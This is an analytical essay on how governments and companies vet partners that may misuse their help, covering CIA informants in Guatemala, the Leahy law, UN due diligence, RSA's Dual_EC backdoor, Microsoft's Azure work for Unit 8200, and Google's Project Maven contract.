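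The CIA introduced a system for checking informants in 1989, but it was meant to catch double agents and people whose information was not worth their pay. An officer could have completed every check without learning that an informant was a murderer. The managers who informally weighed abuse against usefulness also earned their promotions by recruiting productive informants, so, as in Paperclip, the people who wanted the partner also judged him. In a 1994 survey, only 9% of staff in the CIA's clandestine service thought that promotion panels rewarded good work on checking informants.

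Outsiders could not correct those judgments, because the CIA told neither the American ambassador nor policy officials in Washington about the allegations until the end of 1994. Congress had asked for a report every six months on how the agency's programmes in Guatemala promoted respect for human rights. CIA officers took this as a request for good news, so they described human rights classes at the Guatemalan intelligence school and left out most of the allegations against their partners. The Board concluded that the agency's leaders had broken their legal duty to keep Congress informed, although it found no crime.

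CIA officers defended the relationship by saying that close contact had improved Guatemalan attitudes to human rights. Some measures did improve, but the Board could not tell whether the CIA was responsible, and some of the station's closest contacts remained part of the human rights problem. The officers' defense relied on the CIA's leverage, which the agency had rarely used. Before September 1994, it had ended only one relationship with an accused informant mainly because of human rights.

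### The 1995 rule

CIA director John Deutch introduced new guidelines in response. Most accounts date them to 1995, although the Board dates the written guidance to February 1996. The guidelines generally barred relationships with informants and foreign services credibly accused of serious abuses or violent crimes, but senior officials could authorise exceptions in the national interest. Field officers therefore needed approval from headquarters before recruiting such a person. The Los Angeles Times' *Hiring Bad Guys* pointed out that the guidelines set a procedure for deciding whether to employ thugs and did not prohibit employing them.

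The Board approved of the new balance. It accepted that the best sources on terrible activities have often done wrong themselves, and it listed the drawbacks that officials should weigh against an informant's value. These included the moral implications, the damage to American human rights policy, the loss of trust in Congress and the effect on the CIA's own ethical climate. *Coalition Dissatisfied with U.S. Review of Guatemalan Murders* (Green, 1996) reported that Harbury's coalition of human rights advocates thought the Board's report did too little to prevent further killings.

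The agency also reviewed its existing informants, in what officials called an "asset scrub". NPR's *Cia Firings Folo* (1997) reported that it dropped about 1,000, some of them for producing little useful information. About 100 were human rights abusers, mostly from Central and South America, according to Democracy Now!'s *CIA Involvement in Guatemala*. Critics who attribute all 1,000 dismissals to the human rights test therefore overstate its effect roughly tenfold.

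### Whether the rule cost intelligence

In 2000 the National Commission on Terrorism, which Congress had set up under the former diplomat Paul Bremer, asked the CIA to stop applying the rule to terrorist informants. The Commission's *Good Intelligence is the Best Weapon Against International Terrorism* (2000) argued that the rule had deterred and delayed recruitment and made the United States depend too heavily on foreign intelligence services. It also blamed the rule for a collapse in morale and for early retirements and resignations.

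The CIA replied that headquarters had never turned down a request to recruit a valuable terrorist source. Bremer told senators that this missed the point, because officers who expected trouble would not send the request. His fellow commissioner James Woolsey, a former CIA director, added that a spy inside a hostile government may be a decent person, but nearly everyone inside a terrorist group has done something terrible. He compared such recruits to Sammy Gravano, who admitted to 19 killings and went free for testifying against the Mafia boss John Gotti.

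*Report of the National Commission on Terrorism* (2000), the transcript of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing, shows that the two sides were closer than this suggests. Senator Richard Bryan did not object to using unsavory informants but wanted a senior official to approve them. The commissioners still wanted headquarters to assess an informant's reliability, access and value, as it had before 1995. The two sides disagreed over whether an informant's past violence should count as a separate reason against using him.

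A record of no refusals could mean that the rule did no harm or that it frightened officers out of proposing recruits. Comparing the number of terrorist recruits that officers proposed before and after 1995 would help to show which, but neither the Commission nor the CIA published such a count. The Commission relied on testimony from serving and retired officers, who were well placed to know but also had an interest in less paperwork. It cited no particular source whom the CIA had lost. Bremer himself said that sharp yearly swings in counterterrorism funding had also caused trouble at the agency.

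After the attacks of September 2001, CIA spokesman Bill Harlow repeated that the agency had never refused a field request to recruit inside a terrorist organisation, according to News On 6's *CIA says no bars to recruitment of people with unsavory backgrounds*. The agency still loosened its rules on recruiting informants later that year. The Associated Press' *CIA eases rules on recruiting informants* (2001) reports that the change let an officer immediately recruit someone with information on a terrorist threat, but the officer had to inform the head of the clandestine service within a few days and obtain his approval.

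In December 2001, Congress ordered the CIA director to rescind the 1995 guidelines and write new ones that encouraged officers to take risks. The agency was slow to comply. In July 2002, Representative Saxby Chambliss complained that it had altered the guidelines but not rescinded them, according to AccessWDUN's *Lawmaker says CIA will not drop rules blocking recruitment of `unsavory' spies* (2002). The CIA's undated *Terrorism FAQs* describes a looser system in which field managers give approval and keep headquarters informed.

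Judging by the public evidence, the rule probably delayed some approaches and discouraged others, because sending a request through several committees takes time and exposes a junior officer to criticism. No published evidence shows that the rule caused the United States to miss a warning of an attack. In its own account of why terrorist networks are hard to penetrate, the CIA stresses languages, cultural knowledge and danger, which no change to the approval rule would affect. The first revision in 2001 let officers act before getting approval but required that approval within days, which shows that an agency can reduce delay and still keep senior review.

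### How the Leahy law works

Congress passed the first version of the Leahy law in 1996, for counter-narcotics aid, largely because of abuses in Colombia. It later extended the law to nearly all State Department security assistance and added a parallel law for the Defense Department. The State Department's version bars aid to any unit of a foreign security force if the secretary of state has "credible information" that the unit has committed "a gross violation of human rights".

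Officials generally apply the term "gross violation of human rights" to torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. Credible information need not be good enough for a court. Officials consider how the source knows what it reports, whether it has been accurate before, and whether other information confirms or contradicts the report. A single well-supported report from a human rights group can be enough.

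The law applies to units, so the United States can refuse to train one of a country's infantry battalions and still train its coastguard. The unit is normally the smallest group in the field that the report implicates. If an officer applies for a training course as an individual, officials must vet both him and his unit, so that a brigade with a record of abuse can't get training by sending an officer with a cleaner one.

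When an American embassy wants to train a foreign police company, its staff collect the names of the company and its commander, search their own files, and check with colleagues who deal with crime, visas and human rights. They then enter the case in a State Department database. In Washington, the department's human rights bureau and the bureau responsible for the region search government records, press reports and the findings of outside groups. For some countries with good records, the embassy does the checking alone. A clearance normally lasts a year.

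If the State Department finds credible information that a foreign security unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, the unit gets no American aid. The department must promptly tell the foreign government why and, as far as practicable, help it bring those responsible to justice. It must also publish the names of barred units where it can. In 2003, the United States cut off aid to a Colombian air force unit under this rule over the 1998 bombing of the village of Santo Domingo, which killed 17 civilians.

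A unit can regain its aid if the secretary of state determines, and reports to Congress, that its government is taking "effective steps" to bring the responsible members to justice. Under a joint policy of the State and Defense Departments, effective steps are a credible investigation and, where the evidence supports it, a trial or disciplinary process with a proportionate punishment. The Defense Department's law is looser because it has an exception for disaster relief and national security emergencies, and lets the secretary of defense waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances.

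In 2011, the State Department vetted roughly 200,000 people and units. It cleared the great majority and refused 1,766, a little under 1%, because of human rights concerns. The figure is old and, like the CIA's record of no refusals, hard to interpret. Embassies learn which units will fail and stop proposing them, so a low refusal rate may mean either that the law is weak or that it keeps out abusive units before vetting begins.

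American commanders have criticised the law much as Bremer criticised the CIA rule. In 2013, Admiral William McRaven, then head of US Special Operations Command, complained that it was keeping American forces from training partners when the training was most needed. He objected that one man's crime could disqualify a whole unit and that restoring the unit's eligibility took too long. The following year, critics blamed the law for limiting American help to Nigeria against the Islamist group Boko Haram. State Department officials replied that 187 Nigerian military units and 173 police units had passed vetting. The commanders' complaint about slow restoration was stronger, and the joint policy on "effective steps" was partly a response to it.

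### Aid that goes to no particular unit

The procedure depends on officials knowing which unit will receive the aid. They know this for a training course, but much of the aid to the largest recipients consists of ammunition, spare parts and other equipment that goes into national stocks. Israel receives $3.3 billion a year in American military financing and Egypt about $1.3 billion. Officials cannot vet the unit that will use the equipment if nobody has chosen it yet.

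In 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined aid to Egypt. It found that U.S. officials had not completed all the required vetting before training Egyptian forces, and that the State Department had no specific procedures for vetting equipment recipients. Egypt's slow and incomplete answers also hampered end-use monitoring.

Congress has since tried to close this gap. When officials cannot identify the recipients in advance, the State Department must give the foreign government a list of barred units, and that government must agree in writing not to pass the aid to them. The remedy is sensible, but it relies on the recipient government to enforce the ban, and it has no effect unless the State Department is willing to list units.

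Some partners fall outside the law. The law covers only assistance, so a government that buys American weapons with its own money does not face the test. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the Pentagon did not require human rights vetting for the foreign forces it pays to help American commandos under a separate counterterrorism programme. The Pentagon did screen them for spies and for threats to American troops, much as the CIA once screened its informants in Guatemala.

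### Israel and other close allies

Leahy has accused successive administrations of failing to apply his law to Israel. He wrote in 2024 that the United States had never barred an Israeli unit, despite repeated credible reports of gross violations. Israeli cases go through a special forum that the State Department created in 2020. For most countries, working-level staff can stop aid by objecting, but in Israeli cases officials consult the Israeli government, try to reach a consensus, and leave the final decision to senior department figures.

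In April 2024, the State Department announced that it had found gross violations by five Israeli units, all before the war in Gaza, and that Israel had dealt adequately with four of them. Omar Assad, a 78-year-old Palestinian American, died in January 2022 after soldiers from the fifth unit, the Netzah Yehuda battalion, bound and gagged him and left him outside on a cold night. The Israeli army disciplined officers but closed its criminal investigation without charges. In August 2024, the State Department accepted that Israel had taken effective steps, noting that two soldiers had left the army and that recruits would receive new screening and training.

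Secretary of State Antony Blinken denied any double standard. Defenders of the slower process argue that Israel has independent courts and military prosecutors, and that the United States should give them time to act. This is a fair reason to wait for a verdict, but a much weaker one for restoring aid to a unit after prosecutors have declined to bring charges. The law requires steps to bring people to justice, and better training for recruits is not such a step.

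The backlog has grown since. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that a classified study by the State Department's inspector general had found "many hundreds" of potential violations by Israeli units in Gaza, which the department would need several years to review. A unit keeps receiving aid while its case is pending, so delay has the same practical effect as clearance.

The department's capacity to vet any country has also shrunk. In July 2025, it dismissed more than 1,300 employees in a reorganisation that made deep cuts to the human rights bureau. Later that year, it took down an online form that outsiders could use to report abuses by foreign forces that receive American aid. The department said it still accepted such reports by other means, as the law requires. Tim Rieser, the former Leahy aide who helped write the law, said the department was ignoring it.

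### Whether the law deters abuse

A ban on aid to abusive units can keep American money away from torturers without reducing torture. It changes behaviour only if commanders know that abuse will lose them aid, care about losing it, and believe that punishing the culprits will restore it. The GAO found in 2013 that the State Department had not given embassies clear guidance on when to inform foreign governments of a refusal. If a government isn't told why its unit was refused training, the refusal gives it no reason to investigate.

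Supporters of the law point to Colombia, where a court eventually convicted airmen over the Santo Domingo bombing. The American suspension of aid may have helped, but the Inter-American human rights system was also pressing Colombia over the attack. "Bases, Bullets, and Ballots" (2015), by the economists Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu, found that when American military aid to Colombia rose, attacks by right-wing paramilitaries increased more in municipalities with army bases than in those without, apparently because some soldiers colluded with the paramilitaries. The study did not isolate the effect of the law from that of the aid, but it suggests that vetting army units failed to stop help from reaching abusive paramilitaries.

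The better-supported argument for the law is that it reduces American complicity. When officials identify an abusive unit and refuse to assist it, the United States contributes less to that unit's abuses, even if the unit behaves no better afterwards.

### The United Nations' alternative

The United Nations learned a similar lesson in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2009, its peacekeepers supplied food, fuel and transport to Congolese army units fighting rebels in the east. Soldiers from one unit, the 213th Brigade, killed at least 62 civilians around the village of Lukweti, and the UN withdrew its support from the brigade that November. In 2011, the UN adopted its Human Rights Due Diligence Policy to cover all its support to security forces outside its command.

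The Leahy test concerns a unit's past conduct, while the UN policy also requires officials to predict what the unit will do. UN officials may not support a force if there are substantial grounds to believe there is a real risk that it will commit grave violations, and the responsible authorities fail to correct or reduce that risk. A new unit with no record can pass the Leahy test easily, but the UN would still have to consider who commands it and what operation it is about to join.

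UN officials who see a risk in supporting a force may arrange training, place conditions on how the force operates, or ask the government to replace a commander, rather than refuse support. They must then monitor the force for as long as the support lasts, raise any violations with its commanders, and suspend or end the support if the violations continue. American officials, by contrast, normally check a unit before it receives aid and do not have to check again until the next application.

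This gives the UN more chances to use its leverage, but it depends on people in the field who can see what the force is doing and a government that wants the support enough to accept the conditions. In early 2015, the UN refused to support a Congolese offensive against a Rwandan rebel group because the government had put two generals with records of abuse in charge. President Joseph Kabila kept the generals and launched the operation without the peacekeepers. The UN avoided helping the generals but lost any influence it might have had over how their troops fought.

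## Suppliers who could not see the purpose or the use: RSA and Microsoft

Unlike UN peacekeepers in the Congo, who could at least watch the soldiers they supplied, software companies rarely have anyone in the field, and a government customer may want to keep them ignorant. In 2004, the American company RSA Security changed a product in a way that suited the National Security Agency (NSA), apparently without learning why the agency wanted the change. From late 2021, Microsoft worked on cloud storage for Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA. Microsoft says it did not know that the unit was storing civilians' phone calls there.

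### A random number generator with a hidden key

RSA sold a toolkit called BSAFE, which other companies built into their products to encrypt data. Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so the toolkit needed a source of random numbers. In 2004, RSA made an algorithm called Dual_EC the default source. The NSA had promoted Dual_EC. In 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, approved it as one of four recommended random number generators.

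Dual_EC turns one secret starting number into a long stream of numbers that look random. It works on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together, so a computer can multiply a point by a whole number by adding the point to itself repeatedly. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. At each step, the generator multiplies P by its current secret number, called the state, and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as a new secret number, r. It then uses r twice:

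- It multiplies Q by r, drops the first 16 bits of the result's horizontal coordinate, and outputs the rest.
- It multiplies P by r and keeps the horizontal coordinate as its next state.

The generator is insecure if someone knows the number e for which P = eQ. That person can multiply the output point, rQ, by e to get rP, which reveals the next state and therefore all later output.

The trick is easier to follow with ordinary numbers. Suppose Q is 7, P is 21 and r is 5. The generator outputs r times Q, which is 35, and keeps r times P, which is 105, secret. Someone who knows that P is three times Q can multiply 35 by 3 to get 105. With ordinary numbers anyone can find the 3 by division, but nobody knows a practical way to find its equivalent, e, on a curve of this size. Whoever chose the points could have known e from the start, by multiplying P by a secret number to make Q.

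Dropping 16 bits gives little protection, because an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, 32 bytes of output are enough for someone with the secret number to predict what comes next. Many internet connections begin by sending random data unencrypted and then use the same generator to make a secret key, so an eavesdropper with the secret number could use that data to calculate the key.

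### The warning and the contract

Two Microsoft employees, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem publicly in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, a short talk at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They pointed out that the standard did not say where Q came from, but they did not accuse NIST of planting a back door. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained the finding to a wider audience that year in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* and advised people not to use Dual_EC at all. Dual_EC was also about a thousand times slower than the alternatives, so there was little technical reason to choose it.

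John Kelsey of NIST had already asked one of the standard's drafters about Q in private in 2004. According to emails that NIST released ten years later, the drafter replied that Q was in essence the public half of a random key pair, meaning that somebody had made it from a secret number. He added that the NSA had vetoed a more open method of choosing Q and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the algorithm, describes how the algorithm avoided changes to the standard that would have destroyed the back door.

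In September 2013, the New York Times linked Dual_EC to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. That December, Joseph Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA that made Dual_EC the default in BSAFE. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant RSA division had earned the previous year. Former employees told Menn that nobody raised an alarm because business managers, not cryptographers, had handled the deal.

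RSA "categorically" denied a secret contract to put a "known flawed" generator into BSAFE, but its statement, which GeekWire reproduced, did not deny that it took $10 million or that the payment concerned Dual_EC. RSA said it chose the algorithm in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption, and relied on NIST to settle the matter after the 2007 warning.

Trusting the NSA in 2004 was more reasonable than it now looks. In the 1970s, the agency had influenced the design of an important American cipher without explaining why, and academics later found that the design resisted an attack they had not known about. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which weakened the cipher, so this history was a reason to check its advice as well as take it. RSA's defence is poor after 2007. It was one of the most expert cryptography companies in the world, the warning was public,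 and users could avoid the risk by switching to another generator already in the toolkit. Yet RSA kept Dual_EC as the default for six more years and, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, changed it only after NIST recalled the standard in September 2013. NIST removed the algorithm from its draft revision in April 2014.

RSA's reputation seems to have suffered only modest damage. ASIS's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014) reports that at least nine experts withdrew as speakers from the company's annual conference, which draws more than 20,000 people. RSA's chairman, Arthur Coviello, defended the company in his opening speech there. Fear of bad publicity is therefore a weak substitute for checking a request beforehand, especially when, as here, the publicity comes nine years after the decision.

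The public still does not know whether the NSA used Dual_EC to read messages encrypted with BSAFE. But anyone who could replace Q with a value whose secret they knew could also use the back door designed for the agency. In 2014, academic cryptographers did this and broke test connections using one version of BSAFE within seconds. In 2015, it emerged that intruders had put their own Q into firewalls made by Juniper Networks, another company that used the algorithm.

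### Calls from Gaza and the West Bank

Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to design a separate, secured area in Azure, the company's cloud platform. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, while Azure allowed it to store the calls of millions. The magazine investigated jointly with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

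Three intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said that it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the recordings. The archive may have both prevented murders and made arbitrary detention easier, and Microsoft could not separate these uses once the recordings were in storage.

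Microsoft employees were protesting before any of this became public, as Google employees had over a Pentagon contract in 2018. In early 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to the agency's follow-up in Fortune, it also reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which it could then compare with its own targeting systems. In April, an employee interrupted a speech at Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. The company fired her and another protester, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*.

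On 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service. Its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read internal documents. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. That was a large gap, but it did not apply to the calls, which were on Microsoft's servers.

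The joint investigation, published on 6 August, reported that Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a new review. Later that month, current and former employees set up a protest camp at the company's headquarters.

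On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). The evidence concerned the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud and AI subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, but left its cybersecurity work for Israel in place.

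Smith did not name the unit. Microsoft also would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to another of the military's hundreds of Azure subscriptions, according to the AP's report in SecurityWeek. An anonymous Israeli official said the decision would not damage the army's capabilities. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the final account in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft's help.

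### What Microsoft allowed itself to look at

Microsoft promises customers that it will not open their files in an investigation of this kind. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on that promise when they store their secrets on Azure, and Snowden's disclosures made it more valuable. In December 2013, the same month as the Reuters report on RSA, Smith publicly compared government snooping to hacking and pledged to encrypt more of Microsoft's traffic. If Microsoft were willing to open one ministry's files because of a newspaper story, other customers would have to wonder what sort of accusation would lead it to open theirs.

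Covington therefore used only Microsoft's business data, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. It could use these records to determine how much storage the ministry had bought, where that storage was, and which AI services the ministry had used, but not whether a particular file contained a conversation between two people in Gaza. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. Neither his message nor the final summary states outright that the unit had carried out mass surveillance.

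The ban on reading customer files explains why Microsoft could not prove what was in the archive, but not why the May review missed the warning signs. Covington worked under the same ban and still found evidence that supported the reporting. And many of the leaked documents came from inside Microsoft, which could have read them without opening any recordings.

The more likely explanation is that the May review relied too much on what employees in Israel chose to disclose. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, says that some engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence. Staff in Israel, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, appeared to understand the data's military purpose. Senior executives then had to consider whether those colleagues had concealed information when questioned. An intelligence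 source told +972 Magazine that the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what it was storing, but that employees who heard about full servers and audio files could easily guess what it was.

A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company had never been aware of the surveillance, that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. Headquarters may not have known, but a company's responsibility cannot depend only on what its chief executive heard. Otherwise, any supplier could escape blame by keeping awkward facts within a subsidiary.

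### Developments in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Several managers from the subsidiary's governance division reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over management of the subsidiary.

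The final summary, published the following month, mentions none of these departures. It also adds almost nothing to the findings of September 2025, although Microsoft had promised to share its findings with the public once the review was complete. Most of the new material concerns reforms. Microsoft says it is changing how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, and that it will review them again when the scope of the work changes or a conflict breaks out. It has also opened a channel, Trusted Technology Review, for employees to report misuse anonymously.

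Another reform concerns security clearances held by staff in certain countries outside the United States. Microsoft does not say what went wrong, but the risk is that an engineer with an Israeli clearance may know exactly what a customer is doing and be forbidden by law to tell an executive in Redmond. The company then cannot use what its own employee knows.

The ministry remains a customer. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* relays Middle East Eye's finding that the ministry signed a software licence contract worth about $125 million in 2024, running until 2027. The published figures do not show which military units use the software. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the protest camp's organisers still wanted Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military.

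Shareholders have asked for a milder step, a public report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks work. Their proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025. The investors who brought it back in 2026 held more than $300 million in shares, almost four times as much as the previous year's group, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The board recommended rejecting it, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), and the vote was due on 8 December. Four days earlier, Katsoni's *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (2026) treated the affair as a question of corporate complicity in detentions and killings.

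If +972 Magazine's reporting is accurate, Microsoft's contribution was substantial in Lepora and Goodin's sense. One source said that Unit 8200 could have bought its own servers for less, which would make Azure replaceable. Others said that Sariel turned to Microsoft because military servers alone could not hold that much data. Both accounts may be right, since buying and running enough servers would have taken time, but the cloud evidently made the expansion easier. How much Microsoft knew is much harder to establish, and it matters more in judging the company's blame.

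### The checks that would have worked, and their price

RSA had the algorithm but did not know why the NSA wanted it to be the default. It could have refused to change a default for a paying customer until its cryptographers had asked who chose Q and how. Kelsey's exchange suggests that the answer would have been evasive, which would have been reason enough to leave Dual_EC off unless a user chose it.

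Even without getting an answer, RSA could have removed most of the danger by generating its own Q with a published procedure that left no room for a secret multiple. The standard described how to do this, but a product needed the official points to get a government security certificate, so RSA might have lost federal sales as well as the $10 million. No BSAFE user would have given up any confidentiality, since the check concerned only a published formula. Only the NSA would have been asked to reveal a secret, and RSA's duty to the people who relied on its encryption should have outweighed the agency's wish for discretion.

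Microsoft knew its customer was a signals intelligence unit, whose job is to intercept communications, but it lacked a reliable account of what the unit was doing on Azure. The easiest useful check was to compare the customer's stated purpose with its bill. Microsoft says the unit was interested in testing the security of its cloud. Thousands of terabytes of storage and growing use of AI services would have been surprising for a test. A cloud company already measures storage and service use to charge for them, so asking about them intrudes very little on the customer's privacy.

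Usage figures can also mislead, because drone footage or routine backups could fill as much space as phone calls and would look the same on a bill. Unusual figures are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove misuse. Microsoft could have required the ministry to declare in writing what kinds of data it would store and whose data it was, and then interviewed the project's engineers separately from their local managers. The ministry would have had to disclose something about its operations, and it might have lied. After publication, the Israeli army told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found seven weeks later.

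To catch a customer that lied, Microsoft would have needed someone to look inside the archive. A cleared auditor, acceptable to both sides, could have examined a sample and told Microsoft only whether it contained civilians' calls collected in bulk. The audit would have broken Microsoft's promise never to look, unless the contract had allowed it from the start. Other intelligence customers would probably object to such a term, and some would go elsewhere. Microsoft could have afforded to lose their business. Its staff estimated in 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, while the company took in $331.8 billion in its 2026 financial year alone.

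The argument against any such audit is that a tool for inspecting customers seldom stays limited to the worst of them. Governments would ask Microsoft to use it on journalists or opposition parties, and Microsoft would find it harder to refuse once it had agreed to look inside one archive. This is a good reason to keep audits out of ordinary commercial contracts, but a weaker reason to keep them out of a contract for a custom system built for an intelligence agency. In that case, the confidentiality that Microsoft defended as a privacy right belonged to the unit making the recordings, while the people on the calls had no contract with Microsoft and no one to ask questions on their behalf.

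## Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google's employees got the company to give up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply AI to video from American drones. This took about three months. Microsoft's employees also protested for months before their company cut off part of its work for the Israeli military. Other companies then did the Maven work, and by 2026 Google was supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

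### Software to label drone footage

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. It wanted software that would find and label objects such as people and vehicles in the footage, so that analysts knew where to look. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, saw Google as the best possible supplier. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Maven, describes his efforts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). He approached Google's two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google's cloud business, which needed customers, took the job in September 2017. Cukor also hoped it would build a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map showing what the software had found.

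The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team, who valued the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept took this as a forecast of Google's revenue, though her wording better fits the whole programme's budget. Black also linked Maven to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, later told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million.

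In the emails, the executives also argued about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud business's chief AI scientist, advised her colleagues to "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to Business Insider. She feared reporters would accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. Black preferred to announce the deal. Google was working through another contractor, and the Pentagon had agreed not to name Google without its consent, but Black expected the news to leak. "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?" she asked. Google announced nothing, and reporters broke the story in March 2018. In the passages The Intercept published, the executives worried about Google's image but did not discuss whether the work was right.

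### The staff letter and the 2018 principles

Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel Maven and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The letter had more than 3,100 signatures by early April, according to a New York Times article excerpted by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Silicon UK gives a later count of almost 4,000. Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* puts the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 70,000 at the time, so less than 6% signed. About a dozen employees resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and that the work was not for offensive use.

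On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. This was an easy concession, since Google could satisfy its employees without breaking the contract.

A week later, Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and anything else whose main purpose or use was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. The principles also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai said that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

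Peter Asaro, a professor who had helped write an open letter against Maven, objected that governments disagree about the international norms on surveillance. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, he added that even Maven might pass or fail depending on how one read the principles. The weapons clause was also open to interpretation. Software that labels a truck in a video injures nobody, and Google could have said that the software's principal purpose was to inform analysts. The employees had stopped one contract without obtaining a rule that clearly forbade similar ones.

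### The companies that replaced Google

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the military used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. Google also helped with the handover. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said that a new contractor would run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud servers and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this.

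Microsoft began $30 million of related work in 2019 and Amazon $20 million in 2020, according to DatacenterDynamics. Cukor also persuaded Palantir, a data-analysis company he had used in Afghanistan, to build the map he had wanted from Google. TechForge (2019) reported in December that Palantir had taken on Maven. Palantir's product, Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen, where officers can choose targets.

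Maven became important to the US military during the war in Ukraine. In 2022, an American army corps used it to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, 267 of them on its busiest day. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five of the military's regional and specialist commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). The contract was worth $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised its ceiling to $1.3 billion. By March 2026 the system had more than 20,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and the Pentagon planned to give it permanent funding by the end of September.

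### Whether Google's departure mattered

One member of the Maven team blames Google for the deaths of ten civilians in an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. Maven was not used in the strike, and the team member wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Kraus reports the claim, but much of what he recounts from Manson's book counts against it. Google worked on Maven until 2019, its algorithms stayed in use for about another year, and by then Microsoft had started work on the project. The early software also worked badly. Special forces in Somalia disconnected it at first, and even after it improved, more than half of its detections were wrong. Changing suppliers probably caused some delay, but the software could have saved those ten people only if it had recognised them as civilians and the officers had believed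 the result.

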